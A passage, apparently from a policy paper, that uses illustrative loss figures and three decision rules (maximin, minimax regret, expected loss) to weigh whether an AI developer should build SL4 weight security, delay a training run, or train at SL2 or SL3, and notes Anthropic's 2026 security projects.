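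Building SL4 has value even for a developer that accepts the optimistic forecast and would not choose SL4 as its default. Suppose tests reveal the capability outcome before any theft, and the developer pays for SL4 only when it activates it. In an illustrative calculation under the optimistic forecast, adding SL4 to the available SL2 and SL3 reduces the average loss per run from 8.1 to 6.0, a gain of 2.1. Under the pessimistic forecast, the gain is 11.9. Late or unreliable tests would reduce both gains.

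Anthropic's current plan fits this view of the problem better than its old plan did. In April 2026, the company reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. These goals are not hard commitments, though, and a research project is not yet an available security option.

A developer limited to SL2 and SL3 can also delay the run until SL4 is ready. Suppose the lost time adds a loss of 25 and the developer then pays for SL4 as usual. The losses from delay are then 35.5, 45 and 85 for the three outcomes. Maximin selects delay because its largest loss is well below SL3's largest loss of 153. Minimax regret also selects delay, because its largest regret is 31.5, while SL3's is 68 once delay is an option. The expected-loss rule still selects SL3 under both forecasts. If delay were left out of the comparison,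 all three rules would select SL3 and this disagreement would be hidden.

The strength of that conclusion depends on the loss caused by waiting. In the illustrative example, maximin selects delay if that loss is less than 93, and minimax regret does so if it is less than about 43. The expected-loss rule selects delay only under the pessimistic forecast, and only if the loss caused by waiting is less than 7.7.

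If there is a 0.8 probability that a thief could find an equivalent model elsewhere, delay at a cost of 25 is not the best choice under any of the three rules. Its largest loss is 45, compared with 33 for SL3, and its largest regret is 33.5, compared with 1.7 for SL3. A developer that accepts the 0.8 estimate will therefore train without waiting. It will train at SL3 under maximin and minimax regret. Under the expected-loss rule, it will train at SL2 with the optimistic forecast and at SL3 with the pessimistic one. A developer that rejects the estimate still has to decide whether to wait.
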